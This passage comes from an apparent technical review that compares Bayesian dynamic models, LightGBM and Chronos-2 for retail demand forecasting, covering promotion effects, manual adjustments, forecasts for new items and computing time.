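An item model has a price coefficient with a margin of error. If the coefficient is −2, a 10% price cut multiplies the Poisson mean by $0.9^{-2}$, or 1.23. A boosted-tree model has no single price coefficient, but a forecaster can run it with and without a planned promotion and compare the forecasts. When Iyer and Dabbeeru removed the planned promotions, LightGBM's forecasts for the affected periods fell by 4% to 73%, depending on the data set.

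Ansari and colleagues did the same with Chronos-2 on a retail series. Its forecast rose and fell with the promotion schedule, and the forecast range widened when they tried a permanent promotion, which the history did not contain. These examples show that users can get forecasts for different prices from current models, but not that those forecasts are correct. Retailers choose when to run promotions, often before busy periods, so any of these models, including the Bayesian ones, can attribute to price an effect of timing.

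All of them can also miss effects beyond the promoted item and day. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests, adding a promotion usually raised the world model's forecast for the following period too, although shoppers who had stocked up should buy less then. Berry and West's price term has no delayed effect. It also uses only the item's own price, so it cannot represent customers who switch from one spaghetti to another. For the Dominick's data, the world model corrects for switching by limiting how much simultaneous promotions can add to category sales.

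### Changes by hand

Berry and West's framework lets a forecaster change the current distribution of any coefficient. Suppose a nearby competitor closes and a planner expects sales to rise by 20%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The planner can add 0.18 to the mean of an item's level and 0.01 to its variance. The larger variance lets the next few days of sales correct the guess quickly.

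The shared factor extends this to many items at once. If the planner expects a festival to raise Saturday's factor by 0.20, one change in the aggregate model raises the Poisson mean by 11% for an item with a loading of 0.5 and by 35% for one with a loading of 1.5.

A LightGBM user can multiply the finished forecasts by hand or change a planned input. An input for the festival helps only if the training data contain similar events. Chronos-2 is more flexible because the user can supply a new input with its history at forecast time. In one example, an indicator for whether the store was open let it forecast a long closure with little uncertainty and anticipate the reopening. Neither method lets the user state a belief about one effect and its uncertainty, so the Bayesian paper's claim still largely holds here.

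### New items and computing time

Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the items out of training and then forecast them from their recent sales. LightGBM predicted 66% to 93% of these items' actual sales, mainly because it relied on item labels, and the labels of the new items were not in its training data. Without the labels it predicted 85% to 105%, but it became less accurate on the items it was trained on. The world model predicted 89% to 104% and worked for both new items and those in the training data.

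A shared-factor model avoids this difficulty because a retailer can add a model for one item without refitting the rest. The main problem for a new product is still estimating its starting level. The test of unseen items did not include products with no sales, so it does not show whether machine-learning models can solve that problem.

Group indices take almost no computing time. For the other methods, computing time depends on how often the retailer fits the model. Iyer and Dabbeeru made 1,029 runs to tune their two main models, although a retailer would not repeat such a search every night. Chronos-2 needs no fitting and forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor, which works out to about 80 seconds for 10,000 items. The analytic version of the shared-factor model would need roughly 36 seconds to update 10,000 items, plus the time to produce joint forecasts. One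 of the original arguments for the Bayesian design was that joint models were slow. Although these figures come from different hardware and different tasks, that argument no longer holds, because a retailer can now use a pretrained model that processes related series together and finishes in minutes.
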